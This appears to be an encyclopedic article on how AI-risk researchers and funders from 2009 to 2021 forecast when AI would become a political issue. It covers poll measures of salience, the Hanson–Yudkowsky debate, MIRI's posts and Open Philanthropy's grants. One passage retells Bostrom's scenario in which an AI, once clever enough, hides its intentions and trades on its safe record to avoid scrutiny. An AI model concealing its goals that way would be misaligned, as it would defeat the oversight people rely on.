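# Forecasts of when advanced AI would become a mainstream political issue

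## What it means for AI to be a mainstream political issue

Since about 2000, a small number of researchers and donors have worked on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that would match or exceed people across most intellectual work and that people might fail to control. Their plans depended partly on when they expected governments to take up the subject. Those who expected it soon had reason to train advisers and draft laws, while those who expected governments to ignore it until too late had reason to fund technical research instead. Many people in the field did not state what they expected. In November 2022 OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and within a year heads of government were meeting to discuss AI risk, so it is now possible to compare the old expectations with events.

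How the forecasts compare depends on what counts as a mainstream political issue. *Political salience* is how much weight an issue has in politics at a given time, as distinct from what people think about it. "Mainstream" can refer to elite attention, public concern or public salience, which researchers measure differently. Legislators can spend months on a subject that voters hardly think about, and something voters dislike for years may not affect how they vote.

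### Elite attention

Elite attention is attention from legislators, officials, parties and the press. Political scientists distinguish it from the importance that individuals attach to an issue. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance*, an article on estimating people's ideology, describes elite attention as attention from "important actors in the political system".

Researchers can measure elite attention to AI from official records. They count committee hearings on AI, bills that mention it, and how often members use the term in recorded debates, such as those in the Congressional Record in Washington or Hansard in London. These counts are easy to make and go back decades, but the items counted vary in significance. A member of Congress can introduce a bill that has no chance of reaching a vote, and a bill that mentions AI may be a defence budget with one clause on the subject. Counting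 only new laws excludes bills that fail, but it detects attention late because legislation can take years to pass.

Surveys of the elite are rarer. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a poll of senior congressional staff, asked in its April edition which three issues would matter most to Americans in that November's midterm elections. Of those surveyed, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI and data centres. The staff were guessing about voters, and an office may work for weeks on an AI bill while believing that none of its constituents care about it.

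### Concern

Concern is the share of people who say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks them about it directly.

Poll results depend heavily on the question asked. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 American adults surveyed in September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly. In the same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Thinking that AI is developing too quickly is different from thinking that its risks are very serious, although a headline could call either one worry. A trend in concern is informative only if the same pollster used the same wording each time.

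### Public salience

Public salience is how highly ordinary people rank an issue relative to others, so it can fall even when the issue itself hasn't changed. The political-science site Good Authority gives the example of an economic crisis that draws voters' attention away from immigration.

Many pollsters give people a closed list of issues and often ask them to rate each one. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, Hartig (2026) reported that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Every March, Gallup reads out a list of national problems and asks people how much they personally worry about each. In 2026, 61% worried "a great deal" about healthcare, the highest figure among 16 issues, according to Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries*. The average across all 16 was 43%, according to a Gallup passage quoted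 in *Big Worries*, a post on the blog Exploring the Problem Space, so the average respondent worried a great deal about roughly seven issues. Because ratings of this kind do not force people to choose between issues, they measure something closer to concern than to salience.

Some surveys do make respondents choose between issues. Respondents pick one issue in YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US*, and congressional staff picked three in the survey of them. The pollster still decides which issues are listed, so respondents can't pick one that is missing. Until June 2025, YouGov's respondents first rated every issue and then broke any ties. Since then they have chosen directly from the full list, so a jump around that month may come from the new format.

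The *most-important-problem question* is open-ended. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers telephone a random sample of adults (1,200 in July 2026, with a margin of error of four percentage points) and accept more than one answer without suggesting any. Gallup then sorts the answers into categories and publishes the share of respondents who named each. Because some people name several problems, the shares added up to 140% in January 2026 and 133% in July.

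Anyone setting a threshold on this question has to say whether it is a share of respondents or a share of answers. The Comparative Agendas Project's *Gallup's Most Important Problem Codebook*, the guide to an academic dataset built from these polls, converts shares of respondents into shares of answers by dividing each topic's percentage by the total for all topics. In July 2026, 28% of respondents named the government or poor leadership. The total was 133%, so that topic's share of answers was 21%. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien uses shares of respondents. His *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2003) points out that an issue's share of answers falls whenever people name more problems in total, even if just as many people name that issue.

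Gallup's published table for 2026 has no category for AI. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology". The table may undercount mentions of AI, since Gallup might have counted an answer about AI destroying jobs under "Unemployment/Jobs". Any such undercount cannot be large, because the jobs category never rose above 3% between January and September 2026.

### How a worried public can leave AI off the list

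Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults in March 2026, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. Gallup's table for the same month shows an asterisk for the technology category, meaning that more than zero but fewer than one in 200 respondents fell into it. Both surveys reached people by dialling random telephone numbers, as eMarketer's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) records for Quinnipiac's, so a difference between telephone and online samples does not explain the gap.

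Nor does either result have to be wrong. Wlezien offers a simple model of what goes on when a person answers the open question. Each person gives every issue a weight for its importance, and the weights add up to 1. Each person also sees some distance between how things are and how they should be, and that distance is the degree to which the issue is a *problem*. In the simplest version of the model,

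importance as a problem = weight × distance,

and the most important problem is the issue with the largest product.

Suppose a hypothetical voter scores distance from 0 to 10. She gives AI a weight of 0.15 and a distance of 8, for a score of 1.2, and the cost of living a weight of 0.4 and a distance of 6, for a score of 2.4. She would truthfully tell a pollster that AI concerns her very much, but she would name prices as the most important problem. In a country of such voters, polls would show 100% concern about AI but no public salience, because nobody would name it as the most important problem.

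On this model, AI's score can also change when nothing about AI does, because it depends on how AI ranks against other issues. Wlezien tested part of this on Gallup's data. Between 1973 and 2000, more people named economic problems when the economy weakened. From 1945 to 2000, mentions of economic and foreign problems tended to move in opposite directions, but when he split the series, only the years before 1973 showed that pattern. The evidence for a direct trade-off between issues is therefore patchy. Even so, forecasts of AI's public salience depend to some extent on what happens with other issues, such as inflation and war.

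Changing the question's wording does not help much. Some surveys ask for the most important *issue* instead of the most important problem, but Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that people answer the two questions in very similar ways. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked registered voters which one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to talk about. AI was not among the answers that reached 4%. Answers also may not reflect people's own priorities. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, found that in 2005 British respondents often named whatever was prominent in the campaign, so heavy news coverage of AI could lead more people to name it without making them care more about it personally.

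The word "today" in Gallup's question may also make people less likely to mention AI, at least if they see the danger as being in the future. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) found a similar problem with global warming, which respondents rarely mentioned when they heard the standard question.

The open question is therefore a demanding test, and an issue can influence policy without passing it. Good Authority describes "issue publics", small groups who care intensely about one subject, vote on it and give money for it, and who can block measures that most people support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when public salience is low, elites and institutions mostly determine what happens. They are campaigners who want to raise the salience of AI, so they have an interest in making this argument, but their survey of about 10,000 people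 in five countries is a useful check on the American figures. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, although in various polls around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

### Timelines, triggers and forecasts

A *capability timeline* is a forecast of when AI systems will be able to do specified things, such as run a company's accounts without help. A *salience timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified level of political attention. A *trigger* is an event or process that someone expects to make AI a political issue, such as a fatal accident or a wave of layoffs.

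Triggers, salience timelines and capability timelines are easy to confuse. For example, a writer who says voters will care about AI once it takes their jobs has named a trigger. To give a salience timeline, the writer would also have to say when the jobs will go and how long voters will take to react. A capability timeline alone doesn't settle either question. Voters may take years to react, since people can lose work for years before they blame a particular technology. They may also react before the losses happen, because they expect them.

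A full forecast of political attention has four parts: an indicator, a threshold, a date and a probability. An invented example is "There is a 30% chance that, in at least one month before the end of 2027, 5% or more of Gallup's respondents will name AI or technology." The indicator is Gallup's question, and the threshold is 5% of respondents. When the period ends, anybody can look up the recorded outcome, which is called the forecast's *resolution*.

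A forecast that states a probability can be scored. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The forecast above would score 0.09 if AI stayed below the threshold and 0.49 if AI reached it. A single score is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 30% chance do happen, but the average over dozens of forecasts shows whether someone's probabilities can be trusted.

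Statements about politics often lack some of these parts. "Governments will wake up to AI eventually" has no threshold or date, so no event could contradict it. "Congress will not pass an AI law this decade" is much better, but it has no probability, so readers can't tell how surprised the forecaster should be if it turns out to be wrong.

An unstated assumption is weaker evidence still, because a reader has to infer it from what people did. If an institute spends its whole budget on mathematics and nothing on lobbying, its directors may have believed that governments would never pay attention in time, that governments would pay attention and make things worse, or that lobbying was useful but mathematicians were the wrong people to do it. The inference is stronger when a plan would make no sense without the assumption, or when the planners discussed the alternative and rejected it. Even then,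 it gives only a direction and perhaps a rough period, which is too vague to score.

### The organisations

Most of the people who planned and paid for work on AI risk before 2022 belonged to a few organisations. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It worked mainly on the theory of how to make smarter-than-human AI behave safely.

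The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term prospects. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which focused on how states and companies could manage AI, began as a group inside the institute, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe led it there from 2018. It became a separate organisation in 2021, and the university closed the institute in 2024.

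Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, mainly gave away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. 80,000 Hours, which Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started in Oxford in 2011, advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, makes grants and organises open letters on the dangers of powerful technologies.

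Open Philanthropy funded each of the other organisations at some point, and people moved between them. Their agreement about the politics of AI is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected organisations would be.

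## 2009 to 2014: whether governments would notice in time

The first arguments about how society would respond to advanced AI grew out of a dispute over whether it would develop over decades in public view, giving governments time to react, or appear within weeks, too fast for them to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on a blog in late 2008 and in person in June 2011. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records both exchanges. "Foom" is their word for a sudden jump in an AI's abilities.

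### The brain in a basement

The 2011 debate, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, was about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that whoever achieved this first would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. Each step of his argument removes a way AI might have come to a government's attention, though he wasn't talking about politics.

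In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky uses a borrowed phrase, "brain in a box in a basement", for a scenario in which a small team builds advanced AI. A few programmers, much like those already trying to build general AI in 2011, combine their own insights with published science and produce a program that can rewrite itself. Such a team would not put anyone out of work or need legislators to approve its budget.

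A lack of ideas holds the team back. Yudkowsky guessed that building a mind would take about ten more insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality. Outsiders can count computer chips or money spent, but they can't easily tell that somebody has had seven of the ten ideas. The team may also hide its ideas. Yudkowsky said MIRI planned to keep its own most important insights private.

Yudkowsky also expected the last step to be abrupt. A chimpanzee's brain has almost the same areas as a human one and is about a quarter of the size, yet chimpanzees play no real part in the economy. He inferred that a modest change in design can push a mind past a threshold. If he was right, a program just short of the threshold might have about as little effect on the economy as a chimpanzee does, and few people would take it as a warning.

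After the threshold, events would move at the speed of computers. A laptop of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second and a brain, he said, at about 200. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) used the same figure and calculated that the years from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing would correspond to 20.9 hours for such an AI. In the debate he had said eight hours for the time since Socrates, which is too low on his own numbers. A parliamentary committee can easily take a week to arrange a hearing, and in that week the AI would do about 19,000 years of thinking.

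Yudkowsky also did not expect a government to build advanced AI itself. He thought state projects had produced little basic progress in AI because grants rewarded people for writing progress reports, but he acknowledged that this might change over the next few decades.

So governments would have little to notice until the threshold was crossed, and then no time to act. Yudkowsky drew part of this conclusion in the 2013 paper, where he wrote that plans which depend on humans reacting to AIs and restraining them are unlikely to work in the long run. He gave no date or probability for political attention, and nothing in his scenario would prompt it early enough to help. The researcher Matthew Barnett later called the broader premise, that society will not respond seriously until it is too late, the assumption of an inattentive humanity.

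The scenario only partly supports that premise, because it concerns only the one system that gets out of control. Weaker AI could still alarm voters years earlier by taking jobs or causing accidents, so a political fight over AI could already be under way when the team began work in its basement. To rule that out, Yudkowsky also needed weaker AI to stay too limited to alarm anyone, which the debate did not establish.

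Hanson thought it "quite unlikely" that one team could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks, according to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. Yudkowsky summarized Hanson's view as saying that intelligence is made of many small parts that many groups develop in different places, so nobody gets far ahead. AI would then arrive as an industry, with products that officials could see. The audience shifted slightly toward Hanson, from 45–40 for Yudkowsky to 33–32 for Hanson.

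Hanson expected AI to arrive more slowly, but a reader commenting on his summary reported that he separately argued that governments would be too stupid to notice early AI and realise it was about to transform the world. Another reader objected that noticing was the job of bodies such as the National Security Agency, and that the real question was whether military commanders would listen to their own specialists. If the first reader described Hanson's view correctly, both debaters expected little from governments, though they disagreed about how fast AI would come.

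### Muehlhauser's argument for hope

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, raised the political question directly. Muehlhauser's *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013) was a short, rough post asking whether the people who run governments and companies would cope with human-level AI without the special efforts that Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought necessary. He set out an argument that they would. He credited its structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, and added that he did not accept it himself and that Shulman might not accept the details. It has three premises:

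1. If visible signals precede AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals will probably precede AI.
3. If elites take safety measures, they will manage the creation of AI just fine.

One reason to expect elites to heed a warning about AI was that governments had already acted on the risk of asteroid impacts and were spending heavily on climate change. Leaders also had a selfish reason to care, since AI might kill them too, and information was getting easier to find. Muehlhauser replied that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning. His examples of elite failure included the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War.

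Readers argued mostly about the selfish reason. One said the incentives were as bad as for climate change, because whoever holds back bears the loss alone while the damage falls on everybody. Another answered that few people expect climate change to kill them personally. A participant then recalled a similar argument at MIRI about whether people change their behaviour once they hear that something might harm them. That argument ended when one colleague went to ask another how he had decided to ride motorcycles.

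The argument that signals would come was based partly on the record of AI research. New ideas had usually needed years of adjustment before they worked well, and performance in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly improved smoothly. As AI approached, machines would match people at one task after another, faster and faster, and this would change what people believed. Researchers could also chart how good programs were getting at improving themselves. Muehlhauser put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%.

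That is an actual probability, unusual among statements of the period, but nobody could score it because Muehlhauser did not define a visible signal. One reader asked whether the signals had already arrived, since machines beat people at many tasks, and another thought he meant signals of danger. He also did not say who had to see them. A chart that convinced fifty computer scientists would be a visible signal in one sense, but it might not lead to any hearings.

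The last premise was that a serious effort would be good enough. Leaders could use simple rules to find the best experts, such as looking for Nobel prize winners. Early AI systems could help make later ones safe, and arms races might be manageable. Muehlhauser thought the measures would probably not be enough.

In the comments, the cryptographer Wei Dai argued that rewards, punishments, trade and law might control AI systems up to roughly human level, but would fail on anything much smarter. Years without an accident would give elites a false sense of security. By the time they saw that they needed a different approach, the philosophical work behind it would take longer than they had.

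The argument has several steps, so someone could expect elites to respond and still expect them to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that signals have an 85% chance of appearing, that elites then have a 60% chance of taking measures, and that those measures have a 50% chance of being good enough. The chance of a response is then 51%, and the chance of a successful one is about 26%. We therefore can't infer from Muehlhauser's doubts about the outcome how likely he thought politicians were to take an interest.

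The most hopeful reply came from Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell. He thought the world had handled nuclear weapons better than he had expected, since there were more than 10,000 of them and only two had ever been used in war. He expected scientists to take up AI safety "before long", policy advisers to hear about it from scientists, and politicians to hear about it from their advisers. He thought this change in outlook would come "organically", well before AI was imminent. He gave no specific date, but his forecast did not depend on a disaster to prompt the change.

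His critics thought the route was blocked at the start. One wrote that most computer scientists paid no attention to AI risk, so it was unclear why a politician would. The same critic added that a leader who believes you can just unplug a dangerous AI will not worry about it, whatever an adviser calls it. Sinick thought the arguments were no harder than those for man-made global warming, and that thirty years in public would be enough for somebody to put them in a form policy-makers could follow.

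### Collected opinions

Two weeks later, on 15 June 2013, Muehlhauser published a follow-up. He and two interns had gathered what various people had already said on the question, and he warned that the sample did not represent any particular group. His own answer, in *Elites and AI* (2013), was "probably not".

Most of the people he quoted were predicting how AI would turn out, and several did not mention attention to it. The philosopher Ken Taylor thought humanity would make a mess of AI because it makes a mess of everything. Anna Salamon of MIRI disagreed. She said many of her colleagues would call even a 40% chance of human survival absurdly optimistic, but she expected people to have thought about the problem more by the time AI came. The 40% figure is also for survival, not for whether governments would notice.

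Four of the others did say or imply something about when governments would become concerned, and why:

| | When | What would prompt it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, computer scientist | Perhaps years before human-level AI | Its approach becomes obvious | Strong incentives to keep AI under control, though much could go wrong |
| Jonah Sinick | Well before AI is imminent | Scientists persuade policy advisers | About as good as people can manage |
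| Wei Dai | At the last minute | Elites finally take superhuman AI seriously | A scramble that probably comes too late |
| James Miller, economist | Before anybody has built superhuman AI | Its military value | A race in which states accept more risk |

All four forecasts timed attention relative to the arrival of AI, and none gave a year or a probability. To get a year, a reader would have had to count back from a capability timeline published elsewhere.

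Miller warned that governments could notice AI in good time and make things worse by taking an interest. He imagined the American and Chinese militaries each deciding whether to build superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Both would be safer if both went slowly, but each would be tempted to hurry if it expected the other to go slowly, and afraid not to if it expected the other to hurry.

In 2013 Muehlhauser also counted his colleague Yudkowsky among the pessimists, but he had to guess what Yudkowsky expected of governments from a 2009 remark about competing AIs. Asked what political or competitive system would make a world of squabbling AIs safer than getting a single AI right, Yudkowsky had answered that none would. Muehlhauser took this to mean that Yudkowsky had no faith in political elites. A reader objected that a person can think competing AIs are unsafe without holding any view about politicians.

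### Looking for precedents

Muehlhauser's first post had asked for historical cases, and MIRI commissioned Sinick, the optimist from the comments, to study some. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reported his first results in September. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things a person can.)

Sinick and Muehlhauser listed six features that a useful precedent would share with AGI. The threat might arrive at an unpredictable time, and the world would have little experience of it. Dealing with it could require difficult global coordination and a lot of careful preparation. Policy-makers would have strong personal reasons to solve the problem, and failure would be a disaster for the whole world.

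Most of the cases were poor matches for advanced AI. The harms of climate change would fall mainly on poor people in poor countries, which gave policy-makers little personal incentive to act. Solar storms that damage power grids were too small a risk, with expected losses of at most $30 billion a year. Smallpox had existed for thousands of years before the campaign to eradicate it.

The 2008 financial crisis came closest, and Sinick called it a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would cope. The crisis hurt a very broad range of people, apparently including many in power, yet policy-makers still failed to prevent it. Some were overconfident and ignored warnings about unlikely disasters, as when Lawrence Summers and others dismissed the regulator Brooksley Born. No existing agency was responsible for some of the risks, so nobody had to deal with them. Sinick thought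 both failures could recur with AI. But he based his account of the crisis on a single book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and MIRI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

Sinick had barely begun to study two cases that pointed in opposite directions. Governments may have acted surprisingly fast against the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but leaders in the Cuban missile crisis appeared to have made many poor decisions despite having every reason to avoid a nuclear war.

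The six features all help to show how well policy-makers handle a threat, but none concerns how long a threat takes to get onto their agenda or what puts it there. The post dated the first worries about climate change to the early 1970s, the first report of the UN's climate panel to 1990 and a strong scientific consensus to 2001. Those dates suggest that a slow-moving danger can take about twenty years to go from early concern to an official international assessment. Sinick set climate change aside because its expected damage was so much smaller than AI's. That is a fair reason not to use it to judge how hard governments would try, but it matters less for estimating how long they take to notice a threat. MIRI gave no date, trigger or probability for political attention to AI.

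### What MIRI and a future funder assumed

In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, called a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser because he doubted MIRI's strategy. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is the best record of what each side assumed about the outside world.

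Yudkowsky opened with the assumption that civilisation was not working on making AI safe. He did not expect that to change, so he thought MIRI would have to do the work itself. When Steinhardt admitted that he knew of nobody working on how to give an AI the right goals, Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in thirty years. This is close to a dated forecast, though it is about researchers rather than politicians.

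He also described a theory he did not share, that people would ignore the danger until a "watershed moment" when they agreed that AI was imminent, and would then all take it seriously. Amodei said he had offered the same theory. Karnofsky thought it might be true but didn't want to wait, since MIRI could raise the issue's profile among AI researchers straight away. Yudkowsky preferred to assume that what he saw then would continue, and his 2017 essay on fire alarms made a fuller case against waiting for such a moment. Assuming no change is often a good way to predict next year's politics but is much less reliable over thirty years, and he did not explain why the neglect would last, saying that he trusted the observation more than any explanation of it.

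Karnofsky expected far more from governments. He hypothesised that people become serious and cooperate once they recognise a technology as dangerous, and he thought it would be "not that hard" to win over powerful people by mentioning national security. He wanted somebody to look for historical examples, which MIRI had begun to do a month earlier with mixed results. He did not say what would lead people to recognise the danger. Officials who recognise a danger are already paying attention to it, so his hypothesis is mostly about what happens after AI has become an issue.

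The sharpest disagreement was over whether politicians could understand the problem. Yudkowsky cited the physicist Leo Szilard, who got Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about nuclear chain reactions. Roosevelt paid attention, but Yudkowsky thought a president today would not. Amodei replied that the geneticist George Church had obtained $100 million from President Obama, though he conceded that it had taken more than one letter. Yudkowsky then ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He said governments stopped understanding somewhere between viruses and nanotechnology. Amodei answered that government scientists understood the dangers of biology well. He believed the Pentagon's research agency had for a time refused to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

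Yudkowsky thought that if recognised leaders in AI jointly told politicians the country needed AI to fight terrorists, they might get $100 million. He could imagine governments taking an interest in AI as a tool, but doubted that anybody could explain to them the danger of losing control of it.

He also filled a gap in the case he had made in the 2011 debate. He expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction until the sudden jump, so ordinary products would give the public little warning of the real problem. He said he would be "much more optimistic" about civilisation's response if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat worse than the last, that people could plot on neat charts, but he did not expect one. This is a trigger in the full sense, which events could test, but he did not say how unlikely he thought such a series was.

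### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

At the time of the meeting Muehlhauser was starting a group to read a nearly finished draft of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. Bostrom tied the chances of a political response to the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which machines go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any person's. A slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, would give political institutions time to adapt. One that lasted months or years would give people some chance to respond but little time to think. In a fast takeoff, over minutes, hours or days, nobody might notice anything odd until the outcome was settled. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely. (Later writers often call a takeoff of a few years slow, which makes their disagreement with him look larger than it is.)

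The book also has a story in which AI becomes a public issue early. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. A public debate follows, and some people call for tighter regulation. Then engineers build cleverer systems, which have fewer accidents, and everybody concludes that smarter AI is safer. People who had predicted disaster lose their credibility, and when an AI becomes clever enough to hide its intentions, its good record counts in its favour. Bostrom gave the story no date or probability. The accidents that start the debate resemble the trigger that would have cheered Yudkowsky, but in Bostrom's story accidents become rarer as the danger grows, so an attentive public would draw the wrong conclusion.

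## 2015 to 2021: what funders assumed when they began paying for AI policy work

Open Philanthropy started making grants connected with AI policy in 2015, and by late 2020 it had made 37. Its staff published long explanations of the spending, which estimated when AI might transform the world but not when politicians or the public would start to care. Their expectations about that appear only in passing remarks, most of them about officials and hardly any about voters.

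### Karnofsky's case in 2016

In an early review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy staff thought it plausible that people would build AI capable of many or all human cognitive tasks "some time this century". Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) introduced the term *transformative AI* for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In another 2016 post, also titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was moderately confident of that figure and highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He also thought the technology might well be more than a century away.

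In 2016, Karnofsky thought premature regulation was "already a live risk" because AI risk had recently been in the news, partly in exaggerated form. He expected regulation then to do more harm than good, by slowing down useful systems or driving research underground or abroad. He was even interested in funding an institution that would argue against regulation for the foreseeable future, if its analysis led to that conclusion. Others who followed AI closely also thought it was too soon for governments to act, including Andrew McAfee, co-author of *The Second Machine Age*, who wrote that it was "way too early for explicit AI policy".

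He also said that when transformative AI was very close, he expected many people to be intensely aware of its benefits and risks and to work on both. He had put a similar hypothesis to Yudkowsky in 2013, that people become serious once they recognise a technology as dangerous. He thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely overall, and he said this estimate took into account the measures he expected people to take against it. The two men disagreed about the risk partly because Yudkowsky had assumed that outsiders would not respond in time.

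Karnofsky did not say how long before transformative AI people would become intensely aware of it, and the gap could have been ten years or a hundred. His forecast for transformative AI therefore gives only a minimum probability of intense awareness by a given date. If he was, hypothetically, 90% sure that this awareness would come before transformative AI, his 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 would imply at least a 9% chance of intense awareness by then. That chance could have been as high as nearly 100%, since weaker AI might alarm people decades earlier.

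Job losses were one source of early alarm. Karnofsky thought automation might worsen inequality and people's job prospects, but he was less inclined to fund work on it because he expected the effects to develop gradually, giving society chances to respond. He also considered the problem less neglected and less likely to become a global catastrophe. These are sensible reasons for a donor who cares most about catastrophes, but they gave Open Philanthropy little reason to study the effect of AI that voters were most likely to feel directly.

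Karnofsky's colleague Daniel Dewey also expected powerful people to take notice. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, he told an audience of effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers) that they had paid too little attention to "strategic risks", meaning harm from how major actors react to the *prospect* of transformative AI. This category presupposes that some governments would pay attention before the technology existed, though Dewey worried more about what they would do next.

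### Career advice in 2017

People choosing careers needed a view on timing more than donors did, because someone who trains for ten years to advise ministers needs to know whether ministers will be interested in AI by then. Miles Brundage, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote 80,000 Hours' guide for people making this choice. Wiblin (2017) interviewed him soon after the guide came out, in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*.

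The urgency behind the word "desperate" was about research. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage gave three reasons for answering policy questions quickly. Solutions could take a long time to put into practice. Nobody knew when particular AI capabilities would arrive, and sudden advances were possible. And some questions were easier to settle while AI was less advanced and fewer people had fixed opinions or interests. The last reason rests on a political forecast that people would eventually take sides on AI. Brundage saw the lack of interest in 2017 as a chance to think before they did.

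He thought it would "likely be years" before the long-term issues became critical in the practical work of getting policies adopted. He advised people without credentials in the subject to spend the next few years gaining knowledge and experience. He ranked advocacy below research because there were few good proposals to campaign for, though he thought advocacy might become critical later if a solution needed many groups to agree. He wrote that governments seldom came up with new ideas on long-term AI policy but might do so once they appreciated what AI meant for security and the economy. He did not say when that would happen or how to tell that it had.

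In an appendix to the guide, Nick Beckstead, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, listed the questions he most wanted answered. One was which milestones would best track progress toward transformative AI, and how likely each was within 5, 10 and 15 years. Another was how companies, governments and researchers could realistically respond to different scenarios. He did not ask for similar probabilities for the political response, though a forecaster in 2017 could just as easily have estimated the chance of a major AI law over the same periods.

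Carrick Flynn, another researcher at the institute, also advised most people to wait, but for a different reason. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, he argued that much policy work was "on hold" until researchers had worked out what policies would help. He recommended building skills and getting into an influential position in the meantime. (A copy on the Effective Altruism Forum is now headed "No longer endorsed".) His reason for waiting would have applied just as much if Congress had already been interested in AI.

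### The 2019 bet on Washington

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises the US government. Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the American intelligence services, led it. The grant announcement, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, contains Open Philanthropy's clearest written statement from these years about future political attention. Staff anticipated that "demands for government action will become more frequent" if AI research continued to progress quickly in the coming years.

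This forecast of elite attention gives a direction and a condition but no threshold or probability, so it would be hard to prove wrong. Even one extra hearing a year would count as more frequent demands. It also has politicians asking for more as AI improved, which doesn't allow for the possibility that AI might advance quickly while Congress was busy with something else.

US officials were already paying attention to AI as a national security issue. Congress had created a National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and Matheny served on it. Open Philanthropy was more concerned about the kind of attention officials were giving AI. Its staff agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that security officials often thought too much about keeping a technological lead and too little about accidents. The economist James Miller had given a similar warning in 2013, that governments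 might notice AI in good time and start a race.

Staff therefore worried that funding CSET could bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI and security. They also acknowledged that it might be too soon for anybody to give policy-makers useful advice. A funder that thought politicians would ignore AI whatever anyone did would have had no reason to worry about early regulation.

A few weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-2, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, and three of its staff gave 80,000 Hours an interview the same day, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. In it, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said politicians had realised that AI was important and that they should legislate on it. He cited a bill from the Republican senator Ben Sasse against the malicious use of faked images. Clark expected "very significant changes" the next year and the year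 after, especially in Western countries, as they realised that AI was unlike a normal industry. He said every political staffer he had met, in any country, had mentioned needing more to read about it.

Clark's remark is about the closest anyone came to a dated forecast. Read literally, it covers 2020 and 2021, and the European Commission proposed a general law on AI in April 2021. The forecast could be counted as correct on that basis, but one could object that few voters heard of the proposal and that Congress passed nothing comparable. Clark set no threshold that would settle the disagreement. He was speaking for a company that Open Philanthropy had funded, so his view does not show what the funder thought.

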